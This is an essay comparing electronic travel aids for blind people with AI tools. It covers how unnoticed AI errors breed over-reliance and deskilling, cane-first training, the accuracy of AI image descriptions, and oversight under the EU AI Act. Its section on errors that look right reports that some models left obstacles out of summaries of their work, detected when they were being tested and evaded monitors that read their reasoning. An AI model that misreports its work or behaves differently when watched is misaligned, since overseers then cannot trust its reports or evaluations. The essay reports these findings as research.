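A visible miss is a tool's failure that the user notices and traces to the tool. Someone who trips on a kerb while holding an electronic aid knows within a second that the aid failed. A programmer who relies on an AI code reviewer gets no such signal when it overlooks a defect, because the change comes back without a comment, just as it would if it had no defect.

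False alarms are easier to see than missed defects. A wrong comment appears on the screen and wastes the programmer's time at once, so programmers can easily end up judging an AI reviewer by its comments. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 174 code changes, each with one known defect. Google's Gemini Code Assist found only 8.1% of the defects, although 78.0% of its comments were useful. A team that read only the comments would probably have thought well of it.

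The best reviewers in the test found about a third of the defects. The defects had all made it into established Python projects, so they may have been harder to spot than most. The models tested, such as GPT-5.2, are also no longer the newest.

Like users of AI tools, blind travellers don't notice every miss. In the EyeCane corridor, people walked safely past most of the posts they had failed to detect. Some AI errors are obvious, though. If an agent deletes a file that its user needs that afternoon, the user will notice and will probably know what happened. The comparison with the cane holds best for errors like this, and it suggests that they will lead people to stop using the tool.

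### A simple model of visible misses

A short formula shows how much this difference could matter:

visible misses per day = hazards met per day × the tool's miss rate × the share of misses the user notices

Suppose a blind person uses an electronic aid instead of the cane and meets 20 steps or kerbs a day. The aid misses 70% of them, and the person notices every miss. That gives 20 × 0.7 × 1 = 14 noticed misses a day.

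Suppose a programmer uses an AI reviewer on code that contains one serious defect a day. The reviewer misses 20% of these defects, and the programmer eventually notices a tenth of the misses. The programmer therefore notices 1 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 misses a day, or one every 50 working days.

All of these inputs are assumptions. The 0.7 is close to the share of steps that Bleau and colleagues saw EyeCane users hit, but nobody has counted misses by someone who used the device alone in daily life. The table shows how the results change with the inputs.

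| Tool | Hazards per day | Miss rate | Share noticed | Visible misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aid that replaces the cane | 20 | 0.7 | 1 | 14 a day |
| Same aid, user who goes out less | 2 | 0.7 | 1 | 1.4 a day |
| Much better aid | 20 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 in 5 days |
| AI code reviewer | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 in 50 working days |
| Reviewer that misses two-thirds of defects | 1 | 0.67 | 0.1 | 1 in 15 working days |
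| Reviewer whose misses are easier to notice | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 in 10 working days |
| Both of these changes | 1 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 1 in 3 working days |
| Much better reviewer | 1 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 1 in 500 working days |
| AI that writes short scripts, which the user runs at once | 20 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.8 a day |

The gap between the travel aid and the reviewer remains after most of these changes, but it doesn't apply to canes and AI in general, because the script-writing tool fails visibly more often than the much better travel aid.

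Suppose people stop using a tool after five visible misses. The traveller would reach five after about seven steps and drop the aid on the first day. The programmer would need 250 working days, or about a year. Anyone who stopped reading code carefully when the reviewer arrived would by then have gone a year without practice. In the Polish colonoscopy study, doctors' unaided detection fell within three months of the AI's arrival, though later studies found no such fall. The programmer has a roughly 30% chance (0.98⁶⁰) of seeing no visible miss in three months, or about 60 working days.

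The programmer would also overestimate the tool's reliability. In 50 working days, the reviewer catches 40 serious defects and misses 10, and the programmer notices only one of those misses. Based on the 41 defects they know about, the programmer would estimate a miss rate of 2.4%, but the actual rate is 20%. The traveller would estimate the rate correctly because they notice every miss.

### How late people find errors in code

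The share of misses that people notice is the least certain number in the model. Nobody seems to have measured it for AI code review, but several studies show how long errors in code can last.

Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, collected 212 cases from 35 open-source projects in which one change introduced a defect and a later change repaired it. The median time between the two changes was 88 days. The mean was 158 days because a few defects lasted much longer, the longest for 1,215 days. In 129 cases, the defect seems to have made the program give a wrong result with no error message.

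One of these defects was in Pytest, a tool that runs tests on Python programs. A contributor changed how it recognised a virtual environment, a folder that holds a project's installed packages. The change passed review, but twenty-three days later users reported that Pytest was running test files from packages they had installed. The new method missed environments made with conda, a popular package manager, because it looked for a marker file that conda doesn't create.

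The sample leaves out defects that nobody has found, so the typical delay could be longer. It also isn't specific to AI-written code, and the delays might differ when an AI has written or reviewed the change. But if they are similar, they make the model's prediction worse. On average, the first miss that the programmer will eventually notice enters the code after 50 working days, or ten weeks. If it then takes 88 days to surface, more than five months have passed, and the programmer may not remember that the AI reviewed that change.

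*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) tracked 464,900 issues that AI tools had introduced into code and found that 22.7% were still in the latest version, including some that were more than nine months old. Most of the issues were "code smells", which make a program harder to maintain but don't necessarily break it. Programmers may have noticed many of them and decided they weren't worth fixing.

Some errors come to light much sooner. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) looked for repairs in the 30 days after a project accepted a change from an AI agent. It found a verified fix for 4.5% of the changes and a possible fix for 22.9%, and half of the fixes came in the first week. This is evidence that the share of errors that get noticed isn't very low, though a 30-day window misses later discoveries. The agent that made the change also wrote 69.6% of the verified fixes, so a programmer who delegates repairs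 may hardly notice the mistake.

People are also likely to notice some errors more than others. According to *PROBE* (2026), maintainers tend to find and fix bugs that cause an observable failure or contradict what the program is supposed to do. AI agents searching the same code more often reported faults in logic that made results subtly wrong. *PROBE* estimates that 21–27% of the agents' reports match a bug that maintainers would fix within ten years. The rest could be false alarms or real bugs that nobody would have noticed.

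These studies make it plausible that people miss many errors for months, but they don't establish a noticed share of 0.1. To calculate that share, researchers would need to know how many defects the tool missed, including those nobody found. A company could estimate it by planting defects and counting how many its staff discover and trace to the reviewer.

### Noticing an error without losing trust

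In the model, people trust the tool less after a visible miss. This seems obvious when the miss causes a fall on a staircase, but it may not hold when the miss is a false statement on a screen.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), some participants started with an assistant that made false claims and got no feedback on whether it was right. They were harder to persuade than participants whose assistant made true claims, so they had apparently sensed that something was wrong. Yet in the final trial they trusted their assistant just as much as the others did. The paper suggests that people may need an outside authority to confirm an error before it lowers their trust in the assistant.

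A blind traveller can confirm that an aid missed a kerb by encountering the kerb. A programmer might get such confirmation from a failed test or a customer's complaint, and a radiologist from a biopsy. Without confirmation, people may not count even the errors they suspect as misses, which further lowers the share of errors they notice and makes over-reliance more likely.

Feedback doesn't always help either. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) found that after corrective feedback, people may change their opinion of an AI too little or not at all, or may change it but keep relying on the AI as before. Other research fits the model better. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) cites work by Han and Ko, who found that obvious errors can sharply reduce trust and that later corrections can partly restore it. How long people take to drop a tool therefore depends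 on more than the number of visible misses, and the example's threshold of five could be far too low for some people.

### Errors that look right

A kerb is the same height whether or not anyone checks it with a cane, and a traveller who learns what one kerb feels like through the cane can use that knowledge at the next.

AI output is different because developers select for output that passes checks. They train models on tasks with automatic tests and on people's ratings, so the errors that tests and raters catch become rarer. The remaining errors are therefore more likely to look right, even without any intention to deceive.

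In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 patches that AI agents had written to fix problems in Django, a Python web framework. All 90 had passed a standard set of tests, but stricter tests and a further check showed that 55 were wrong. Each model reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work it does before answering. The best combination of model and effort accepted 45% of the wrong patches, and the worst accepted 78%. Across all reviews, the models rejected only about 9% of the correct patches, so a programmer would have seen few false alarms to warn them that the reviewer was unreliable.

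Shen and his co-authors point out that for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original problem report may not have required what the stricter test checked, so the reviewers may have been right to accept some of those patches.

A model's account of its own work can also omit what a checker most needs to know. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reports that in two tests these models failed to mention obstacles that blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than an earlier model did. A user who reads only the summary might assume that the agent finished the whole job. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions, so the problem can be reduced by changing the tool, unlike the height of a kerb.

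Some models also seem to detect when they are being tested. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra, and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz therefore expects evaluations to become more misleading over time. If a model behaves better under test than in ordinary use, even a careful buyer will underestimate its miss rate, which makes over-reliance more likely. Nothing in the history of travel aids resembles this problem.

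### Who chooses the tool and who gets hurt

Blind travellers mostly decide for themselves whether to carry an aid, and they are the ones who fall if it fails. This makes them more likely to stop using a bad aid, because they have both the evidence that it is bad and the power to give it up.

Employers often choose AI tools for their staff. A programmer who distrusts an AI code reviewer may still have to use it, and may not have time to reread all the code. The employer sees how quickly the team finishes its work but not the defects that nobody has found. Staff are therefore less likely to stop using the tool altogether, though they can still ignore its output, as many doctors do with automated drug warnings.

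An employer could also learn more about the reviewer's failures than any one of its staff. If 100 programmers each have 0.02 visible misses a day, the company has two a day. Each programmer would see one every ten weeks and might dismiss it as bad luck, but a company that recorded them centrally would soon have enough to estimate how the reviewer fails. A lone traveller can't pool records with others in this way, but has little need to with 14 misses a day.

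The harm from a missed defect often falls on someone other than the person checking. In the Pytest case, it fell on users who had no part in the review, and a patient bears most of the harm from a missed tumour. Programmers and doctors care about such harm and may face complaints or lawsuits, but these come later and less reliably than a cane user's bruise. This difference makes over-reliance on AI tools more likely. It is smaller for people affected by faults in their own work, such as a programmer who has to get up at night when the system breaks.

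### What people can fall back on

A traveller who gives up an electronic aid can go back to the cane the same day. The cane is cheap, needs no battery and works as well after a year in a cupboard as before, though the user may be out of practice. Berthe and colleagues note that Hoover's method from 1944 is still in use, so someone who learned it decades ago doesn't need to learn a new one.

Without an AI code reviewer, a person has to read the code, which is slow and depends on the skill that may be fading. Returning to human review also gets harder as AI writes more of the code. Shen and colleagues cite a study of 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, an AI coding tool. These projects added almost four times as much code in their first month with it as they had before, but the increase did not last beyond about two months. Shen and colleagues also cite records from more than 10,000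 developers, in which review time per proposed change rose by 91% in teams that used AI heavily.

Each review in the experiment cost about nine cents with Claude Opus 5.5, the largest of the three models, and half a cent with the smallest. A programmer paid $60 an hour earns nine cents in about five seconds, so even a manager who knew that the AI missed half of the defects might keep it and hope that the ones it missed were minor.

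This difference makes reliance and deskilling more likely, since people have less reason to drop a tool when the alternative takes much more work. The difference is smaller when the old method is still part of the job. A doctor doing a colonoscopy has to look at the screen anyway, so switching the AI off adds almost no work.

### How fast the tools improve

Electronic travel aids have improved slowly. The EyeCane study appeared about sixty years after the Sonic Torch, and its users still missed most low steps. A traveller who rejected such an aid could wait ten years before reconsidering and lose little.

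AI models change within months, so people's experience of them goes out of date. Someone who gave up an AI reviewer because it was often wrong may ignore later versions that are useful, and someone who learned to trust one version may trust a later one that has different faults. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as its predecessor on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, so a user who relied on the earlier model's summaries would have had little reason to expect more omissions from the new one.

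In the model, improvement also makes the tool's remaining misses harder to learn from. If its miss rate falls from 0.2 to 0.02, visible misses fall from one every 50 working days to one every 500, or about one every two years. The programmer then has almost no evidence about how the tool fails and little reason to keep in practice, so deskilling becomes more likely. But losing the skill also does less harm, because the tool now misses one serious defect every 50 working days instead of one every five.

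It is unclear whether AI-written code is already more reliable than people's. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that changes from agents led to bugs slightly less often than changes from people. But *Who Finishes the Job?* found that the odds of a change later receiving a verified fix within 30 days were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes as for people's in the same projects. Both findings could be true if agents' mistakes come to light sooner, which would raise the share that people notice.

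### What an analogy can prove

To argue by analogy is to infer that an outcome in one case will probably occur in another because the two cases share some features. The inference is only as good as the reason for thinking that those features caused the outcome.

According to the argument from the cane, people abandon tools that take over checking they used to do themselves. But guide dogs also take over much of what the cane does, and people have kept using them for a century. Knowing that a tool takes over checking is therefore not enough to predict whether blind travellers will abandon it, let alone radiologists or programmers.

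It is also too easy to find an analogy for any conclusion. The Sonic Torch suggests that people will reject AI tools, satellite navigation in the Arctic suggests that they will adopt the tools and lose a skill, and the slide rule suggests that they will lose a skill without harm. We would need evidence about AI to know which case resembles it in the respects that matter, and that evidence could support a prediction without the analogy.

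As an analogy, the history of travel aids can still suggest what to measure in an AI tool, such as how quickly people feel the effects of a miss. The model expresses this in numbers that researchers could check for a particular tool.

However, the model doesn't explain the travel aids very well. The boys who tested the Sonic Torch did worse than those without it, yet they were sorry to give it back. If frequent failures always made people dislike a tool, the boys would have been glad to return it. The model also does little to explain why few people bought aids like the Miniguide, which people used with a cane. The cane found most of what these aids missed, so their users had few painful misses. Visible misses are at most one of several reasons people stop using a tool.

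### Observations that would count against the model

The model makes predictions that could turn out to be wrong. Any of these findings would count against it:

- **People keep a tool that often fails in plain sight.** This would be most telling if they were free to drop it, had a cheap alternative, and gained little from the tool when it worked.
- **Knowing about misses makes no difference.** A company could choose half of its teams at random and send them a monthly list of the serious defects that the AI reviewer had passed. The model predicts that these teams will check more carefully than the others. If they don't, the number of visible misses isn't what controls reliance.
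- **People find most serious misses quickly.** If planted defects showed that programmers noticed and traced more than half of the reviewer's misses within a few weeks, the model's long period of unearned trust would mostly disappear.
- **Skill lasts even when misses stay hidden.** The model shows only that there is time for skill to fade. If people relied on a tool for years, rarely saw it fail and still did as well as ever without it, the time would not matter. The Norwegian and Japanese colonoscopy studies lean this way, although their doctors may never have relied on the AI much.
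- **Skill fades just as fast with a tool that fails visibly.** People would then be losing practice for some other reason, such as a heavier workload, and making the misses easier to see would not protect the skill.

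## Whether to learn and practise the unaided skill first

Cane instructors have to decide when a student should start using phone apps and AI tools, although no one has yet settled how these tools affect skill. Some teach the cane and other unaided skills first and bring in the tools later. Others object that this makes people wait for help they already need. Hospitals face a similar choice when they train beginners, and they also have to decide how often experienced staff should work without AI tools.

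### Altman's argument for waiting

Jeff Altman has taught cane travel for 36 years. Altman (2025), in *Striking the Technology Balance*, an article for the National Federation of the Blind's magazine *Braille Monitor*, argues that students should get a digital tool only once they are proficient in the equivalent skill without it. He gives these examples:

- Braille before a digital recorder for taking notes;
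- route planning before Google Maps;
- the local address system before a navigation app;
- street crossing before Oko, an app that tells the user when the walk signal is on.

Altman's main reason is that people tend to think the easier method is the better one. A student who starts with an app may see no point in learning the harder method, and so never find out where the app is worse. He also thinks a tool often covers only part of a task. Oko reports the signal, but a pedestrian still has to line up with the crossing and listen for turning cars.

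He also wants students to learn to solve problems when their first method fails. Many have sat in his office with a smartphone, frustrated that they couldn't find directions to a business online, and never thought to phone the business and ask.

Altman's students also wait until after their training to get a guide dog. He says most guide dog schools require at least basic cane skills. Staff at two schools told the American Foundation for the Blind that a lack of these skills was their second most common reason for refusing applicants. But a dog's handler still has to know the route, so the requirement is a weaker precedent for teaching unaided skills before someone uses a tool that can also work out the route.

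### The student who couldn't find the bus shelter

One of Altman's students was doing a drop route, an exercise in which an instructor leaves the student at an unknown spot to find the way back. She had worked out roughly where she was and wanted to find a bus shelter as a landmark. She turned on her phone's GPS, which was against the rules. For more than half an hour she walked back and forth, following directions to go west and then alerts that she had gone too far. Several times she came within twenty feet (6 m) of the shelter and turned round.

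An instructor finally asked her what else she could try. She decided to walk further west, and found the shelter within a few minutes.

This is a good example of over-reliance, but it only partly supports Altman's rule. The student was already learning to travel without GPS, and she had enough skill to find the shelter once someone prompted her, but she lacked the judgement to stop following the phone. Learning the skill first may make that judgement possible, but it didn't ensure it here. She may also have learned more about GPS from that half hour than she would have from a rule against using it.

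Another student used Seeing AI, an app that describes images from a phone's camera, to decide when his chocolate chip cookies were done. They came out too crisp. The next day he used a method that needed neither sight nor an app, and they came out right. He could detect the first day's mistake by tasting the cookies.

Altman also tried Be My AI, another description app, to see how much it could help with travel. It described parked cars, the blue sky and the shadows of branches, but had trouble recognising driveways, bus shelters and intersections. That is a serious weakness in a travel aid, but this was an informal trial of one app, and the models behind such apps have changed since.

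Altman's view is common among instructors. Mobility teachers in a presentation from the Texas School for the Blind and Visually Impaired also said that students need some mobility skills before they add technology, and that no technology can replace the white cane.

Kyle Keane, a blind researcher at the University of Bristol, gives another reason to keep the unaided skill. In WBUR's July 2025 radio programme *How AI tools are transforming the lives of people with disabilities*, he describes a game called "bats versus bots" that he used to play with a friend who helped him adapt to blindness. The friend would attempt a task without technology while Keane used his devices, and the friend frequently won. Sometimes Keane's device did something impressive, then failed at the same task the next time.

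Keane also worries that a company can remove a feature at any moment, which can't happen with a cane. He said that teachers at schools for the blind need to know whether a child will still be able to rely on a system in one, ten or twenty years.

### The case for starting with the tools

In his own article, Altman quotes Curtis Chong, who notes that some people need an iPhone to unlock their apartment door or pay for the washing machine. Chong says that training centres are beginning to start their technology lessons with the iPhone for this reason. An excellent cane traveller who has to wait several months for a phone lesson might be unable to get into their building.

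Both sides can appeal to informed choice, the principle that people should decide for themselves once they know the options. Altman argues that students can't compare an app with an unaided skill they have never properly learned. An opponent could reply that adults often choose sensibly between methods they haven't mastered, and that a centre that withholds the app has already chosen for them. A person who has heard about an app's faults may still reasonably decide that months of training aren't worth it.

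This objection is stronger for older people. The first programmes were for young soldiers who had suddenly and permanently lost all their sight, according to *Teaching Use of Visual and Non-Visual Techniques* (2002), a talk on the traditional approach to cane teaching. A person of 80 who is slowly losing sight and has arthritis and poor hearing may never become a confident cane traveller. If people must be proficient with the cane before they get the tools, that person may never get them.

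Lessons are also scarce, especially for older people and others who are not looking for work. One person told the American Foundation for the Blind that their training was about 20 minutes on a busy street while an instructor watched and said they were doing great. Where there is no instructor, requiring people to learn the cane first can leave them with no help at all. Some guide dog schools have begun to teach the missing skills themselves, one of them in a week-long course.

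The strength of these objections depends on the task. An older person with no cane skills can use an app to read the post, and a mistake will often be harmless. If the same person relies on an app to walk towards a staircase, a mistake could be fatal. It is therefore reasonable to insist that people learn the cane before they travel with an electronic aid, but much less reasonable to insist that they learn Braille before they use an app that reads letters aloud.

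### Studies of how to train people

There is little evidence on which order of training works best. Chamberlain's *Self-Confidence Levels in Sequential Learning Versus Structured Discovery Cane Travel* compared two approaches to teaching cane travel. Conventional courses usually begin by teaching students to walk holding a sighted person's arm. Structured discovery, the method Altman uses, begins with the cane and soon has students solving problems alone.

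Twenty people who had taken structured discovery courses and 20 who had taken conventional courses answered an online survey. Chamberlain reports that self-confidence was 32% higher in the structured discovery group, based mainly on how often and how far people travelled and whether they needed more training. Three of the conventionally trained people always used a sighted guide away from home, compared with none in the structured discovery group.

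The study can't show that the order of lessons caused the difference. Participants weren't randomly assigned to courses, and more confident people may have chosen the more demanding one. The difference, three people versus none, could also easily be due to chance. Only a quarter of the conventional group remembered the sighted guide as their first lesson, so most of that group may not have had the lesson order that Chamberlain blames. Chamberlain is also certified in structured discovery. The survey excluded anyone over 70, which left out most of the people for whom the rule is hardest to follow.

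One of its findings supports the critics of both methods. Of the 40 people, 75% said nobody had told them at the start that they could choose between two kinds of instructor.

Randomised trials also don't show whether people should learn the unaided skill first. In the Cochrane review *Orientation and mobility training for people with low vision*, Virgili and Rubin searched for trials up to March 2010 and found two, with 63 people in total. Both compared lessons from a trained volunteer with physical exercise, and neither showed a clear difference. The trials were too small and too poorly designed to show that training doesn't work, and they didn't compare different orders of lessons.

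*Usefulness and acceptability of a standardised orientation and mobility training* (Ballemans, Zijlstra and colleagues, 2012) describes a later Dutch trial that compared standardised with regular training for partially sighted older adults. The participants learned to use an identification cane, which is meant mainly to show others that its user has poor sight. Here too, everyone learned with a cane, so the trial could not test whether an app should come first.

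Researchers could test Altman's rule by giving half of a group of beginners a navigation app from the first lesson and the other half only after they could plan routes alone. Six months later, everyone would travel one unfamiliar route with the app and another without it. If the early group did as well as the late group on both routes, there would be little reason to make people wait. A third group could use an app that asked for the student's own guess before giving directions. In the experiments on AI and learning, high school students whose AI tutor held back the answers learned as much as those without AI, so this kind of app might make the order of lessons matter less.

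### How blind people use AI descriptions

Many blind people already combine AI tools with older aids. In an American Foundation for the Blind survey, about three-quarters of guide dog users also used a smartphone while travelling. Those who used services in which a person or software describes the surroundings mostly used them when they were lost or needed to find something specific, such as a sign in an office building.

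Keane carries a white cane everywhere and sometimes photographs a street to plan a route. If the AI tells him to walk to a blue car, he asks whether the car is to the left or right of the truck he can hear. The truck gives him a fixed point, but if the AI confuses left and right, he sets off the wrong way.

The tools are also useful at home. Healio's *AI tools demonstrate effectiveness at helping people with vision loss complete tasks* (2025) reports a study in which people with vision loss tried AI apps and smart glasses on 14 everyday tasks. The tools helped most with tasks involving text, and most participants liked them.

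A similar app also made many of its mistakes with text. Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, asked 20 blind and low-vision people to use the app for two weeks in late 2024. The app, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, described each photo in one sentence and then answered questions about it. The researchers checked its answers to the 549 questions that could be answered from the photos.

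| Result | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 311 | 56.6% |
| Correct but incomplete | 35 | 6.4% |
| Partly wrong | 43 | 7.8% |
| Entirely wrong | 79 | 14.4% |
| No answer | 81 | 14.8% |

The app gave false information in 122 of the 468 answers it provided, or about one in four. Errors were more common for questions about text and graphics, occurring in 54 of 156. Some errors were small but dangerous, such as giving a medicine dose as 200 mg instead of 100 mg.

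The participants trusted the app more than this record justified. They rated its trustworthiness 3.76 out of 5 on average, and chose one of the two lowest ratings in only 26 of 446 completed diary entries. They typically gave those low ratings when they had acted immediately on a wrong answer or asked a sighted person. One participant asked whether some cheese had blue mould on it, and the app's answer was no, but a friend nearby saw the mould.

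The opening descriptions may have encouraged this trust, because 91.8% of them contained no false details. A person who hears an accurate description of a medicine bottle has no particular reason to doubt the dose that follows. All the participants had used such apps before, so inexperience doesn't explain their trust. The researchers had also told them not to base critical decisions on the AI alone.

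Newer models make fewer mistakes than GPT-4o, but seeing is still one of their weaker abilities. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. One question showed a picture of coffee mugs and asked how many of those in front were not steaming. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of all questions correctly on a single try, so the 73% figure doesn't mean that models got that share of the visual questions wrong. The researchers also grouped the questions into families of four close variants. On average, the same five models answered every variant correctly on all four tries in only 85.8% of families. A blind user who tests an app on one label and gets the right answer therefore can't be sure it will get the next one right.

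The test probably overstates how often the models fail in ordinary use, because each family of questions started from one that at least one model had already got wrong. But blind people's photos are often blurred or badly lit, which may make failures more common. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which has 2,876 visual questions that are easy for people, also found consistent weaknesses.

### Checking a description without sight

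A cane can confirm an app's report of a kerb but not its reading of the dose on a medicine label. In *More Than Just Access*, Dey, Saifuzzaman and Akter (2026) interviewed 19 blind and low-vision users of AI tools about how they decide what to believe. People found errors most easily when they already knew something about the subject, which is how one caught a wrong measurement. They were therefore least able to check the AI on subjects they knew little about, and that lack of knowledge was often why they had asked it.

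The interviewees preferred to ask a person about medical, financial and navigation questions. A relative can look again or admit to being unsure, while an AI may give a wrong answer as confidently as a right one. This seems a sensible rule, but the user has to know in advance which questions matter, and a question about dinner can turn out to involve an allergy. Convenience also makes people less strict about the rule, as one participant admitted about photographing bank cards and other private things, though the worry there was privacy rather than accuracy.

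Researchers have looked for checks that don't need a sighted helper. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025) reports that blind users became more sceptical when shown where several AI descriptions of the same picture differed. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) cites an earlier system, ImageExplorer, which let blind people explore the parts of an image by touch and made them more sceptical of AI errors than people who read captions.

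More scepticism helps only if it is directed at incorrect descriptions. Someone who doubts every description equally will reject true ones too. Comparing descriptions from different models also fails when the models make the same mistake.

Altman's rule is hard to apply to some of these tasks, such as reading a printed label, which a blind person cannot do unaided. The nearest equivalents are to ask someone, or to add a Braille label after a sighted person has read the printed one once. The fallback here is help from other people, which a blind person can also lose if they stop asking for it. But the participants in Dey's study mostly said they used AI for small requests and still asked friends and relatives for help with the ones that mattered.

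### Unaided practice for pilots and doctors

Pilots and doctors have unaided skills they can practise. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration, concerned about errors in manual flying, issued a safety alert encouraging airlines to let pilots fly by hand in suitable conditions, such as when the workload was low. The alert was advisory and set no minimum number of hours of manual flying.

Flying by hand may not exercise the skills most at risk. The pilots Casner and colleagues tested had kept their manual control better than their ability to track their position, and a pilot who steers by hand while following the map practises only manual control. Similarly, a doctor would have to practise searching the whole scan without the software's marks, because pressing the buttons or moving the camera is not the skill that fades.

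Ophthalmology Times' *Using medical AI as 'autopilot' risks deskilling of clinicians* (2026) describes recommendations from doctors in London and flight safety experts at Lufthansa. They want hospitals to measure how well doctors work without AI and to require a minimum amount of unaided practice. They also suggest unannounced breaks from AI, and simulator sessions in which the AI fails. They say beginners should learn to reason independently before they get the tools, which is close to Altman's rule. If doctors stop understanding what a system is doing, they should reduce the automation step by step until they understand it again.

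The experts base these proposals on an analogy with aviation, and the colonoscopy studies show why hospitals would need to test them. Doctors in Poland and Yokohama both alternated between working with and without AI, but unaided detection fell only in Poland. Regular unaided work may help maintain performance, but it evidently doesn't guarantee it.

Unaided work also has a cost for patients. The pooled colonoscopy trials suggest that AI could raise the number of patients with a detected adenoma from 250 to between 288 and 315 per 1,000. If a clinic switched the AI off for one examination in ten, the expected loss per 1,000 patients would be

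0.1 × (288 − 250) = 3.8 to 0.1 × (315 − 250) = 6.5

If doctors practised without AI, they would miss adenomas in about four to seven more patients per 1,000. Most of the extra growths that AI finds are tiny, so the harm would probably be smaller than this suggests. A clinic might accept this harm if the practice prevented a larger loss, but nobody has shown how much practice is enough.

Unaided practice is a poor way to measure skill at detecting rare diseases. Suppose a radiologist reads 1,000 mammograms a month, 100 of them without AI, and that 5 in 1,000 show cancer. The unaided readings will include one cancer every two months on average. It would take more than eight years to accumulate 50 cancers, and even 50 would give only a rough estimate of the share the radiologist misses.

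Old scans are a better source of practice. A hospital could assemble 100 past mammograms, half of them from women later found to have cancer, and have each radiologist read them without AI once a year. This would put no patient at risk, and radiologists would learn the same day which cancers they had missed. The main drawback is the time it takes. Radiologists may also look harder during a test than in routine work, so a good score would show that they still have the skill but not that they use it every day.

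### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Doctors can also practise on every case by recording their own judgement before they see the AI's. This applies Altman's order to a single task. His student could have done the same by judging where the shelter was before she turned on the GPS.

Experiments suggest that people follow AI advice less when they record their own answer first, but they don't always get better at judging when to follow it. Fogliato and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI advice. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the advice were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. They may have become attached to their first answer.

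Whether recording an answer first improves decisions depends on whether the doctor or the AI is usually right when they disagree. Suppose they disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, and in ten of them the doctor keeps a recorded answer that they would otherwise have changed. If the AI is right in 70% of disagreements, the doctor makes seven new errors and avoids three, a net loss of four correct answers. If the AI is right in only 30%, there is a net gain of four. With a very accurate tool, the method may therefore reduce accuracy now while keeping the doctor in practice.

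People may also dislike having to decide first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways of making people think before they accepted AI advice, including having them decide first. Together, these reduced over-reliance compared with showing the AI's answer and an explanation, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. A hospital that made doctors decide first would have to expect complaints, and some doctors might type in anything to get to the AI's answer.

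The extra time matters most where the tool's purpose is to save work. In the Swedish breast screening trial, AI saved work by removing most second readings. Asking the remaining radiologist to read each scan before seeing the AI's marks would keep most of that saving, since somebody already has to look at the scan. A programmer who had to write the code before seeing the AI's version would lose nearly all of the saving. It would take less time to predict what a change should do and which inputs might break it before reading the AI's review.

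### What Article 14 requires

European law addresses some of this. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, which include AI for hiring and many medical devices. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
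- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override its output;
- intervene or stop it safely.

For some systems that identify people from their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Another article requires the organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

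Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't require overseers to show that they could do the task without the AI, or to practise doing so. A radiologist could know about automation bias and have the authority to override the software, yet no longer be able to recognise a tumour it missed. The requirement for competence might cover this, but the Act doesn't specify a test.

The Act, as passed in 2024, set August 2026 as the start date for listed uses such as hiring, and August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Anyone who has to comply should check the Act's current text for the date that applies to their system.
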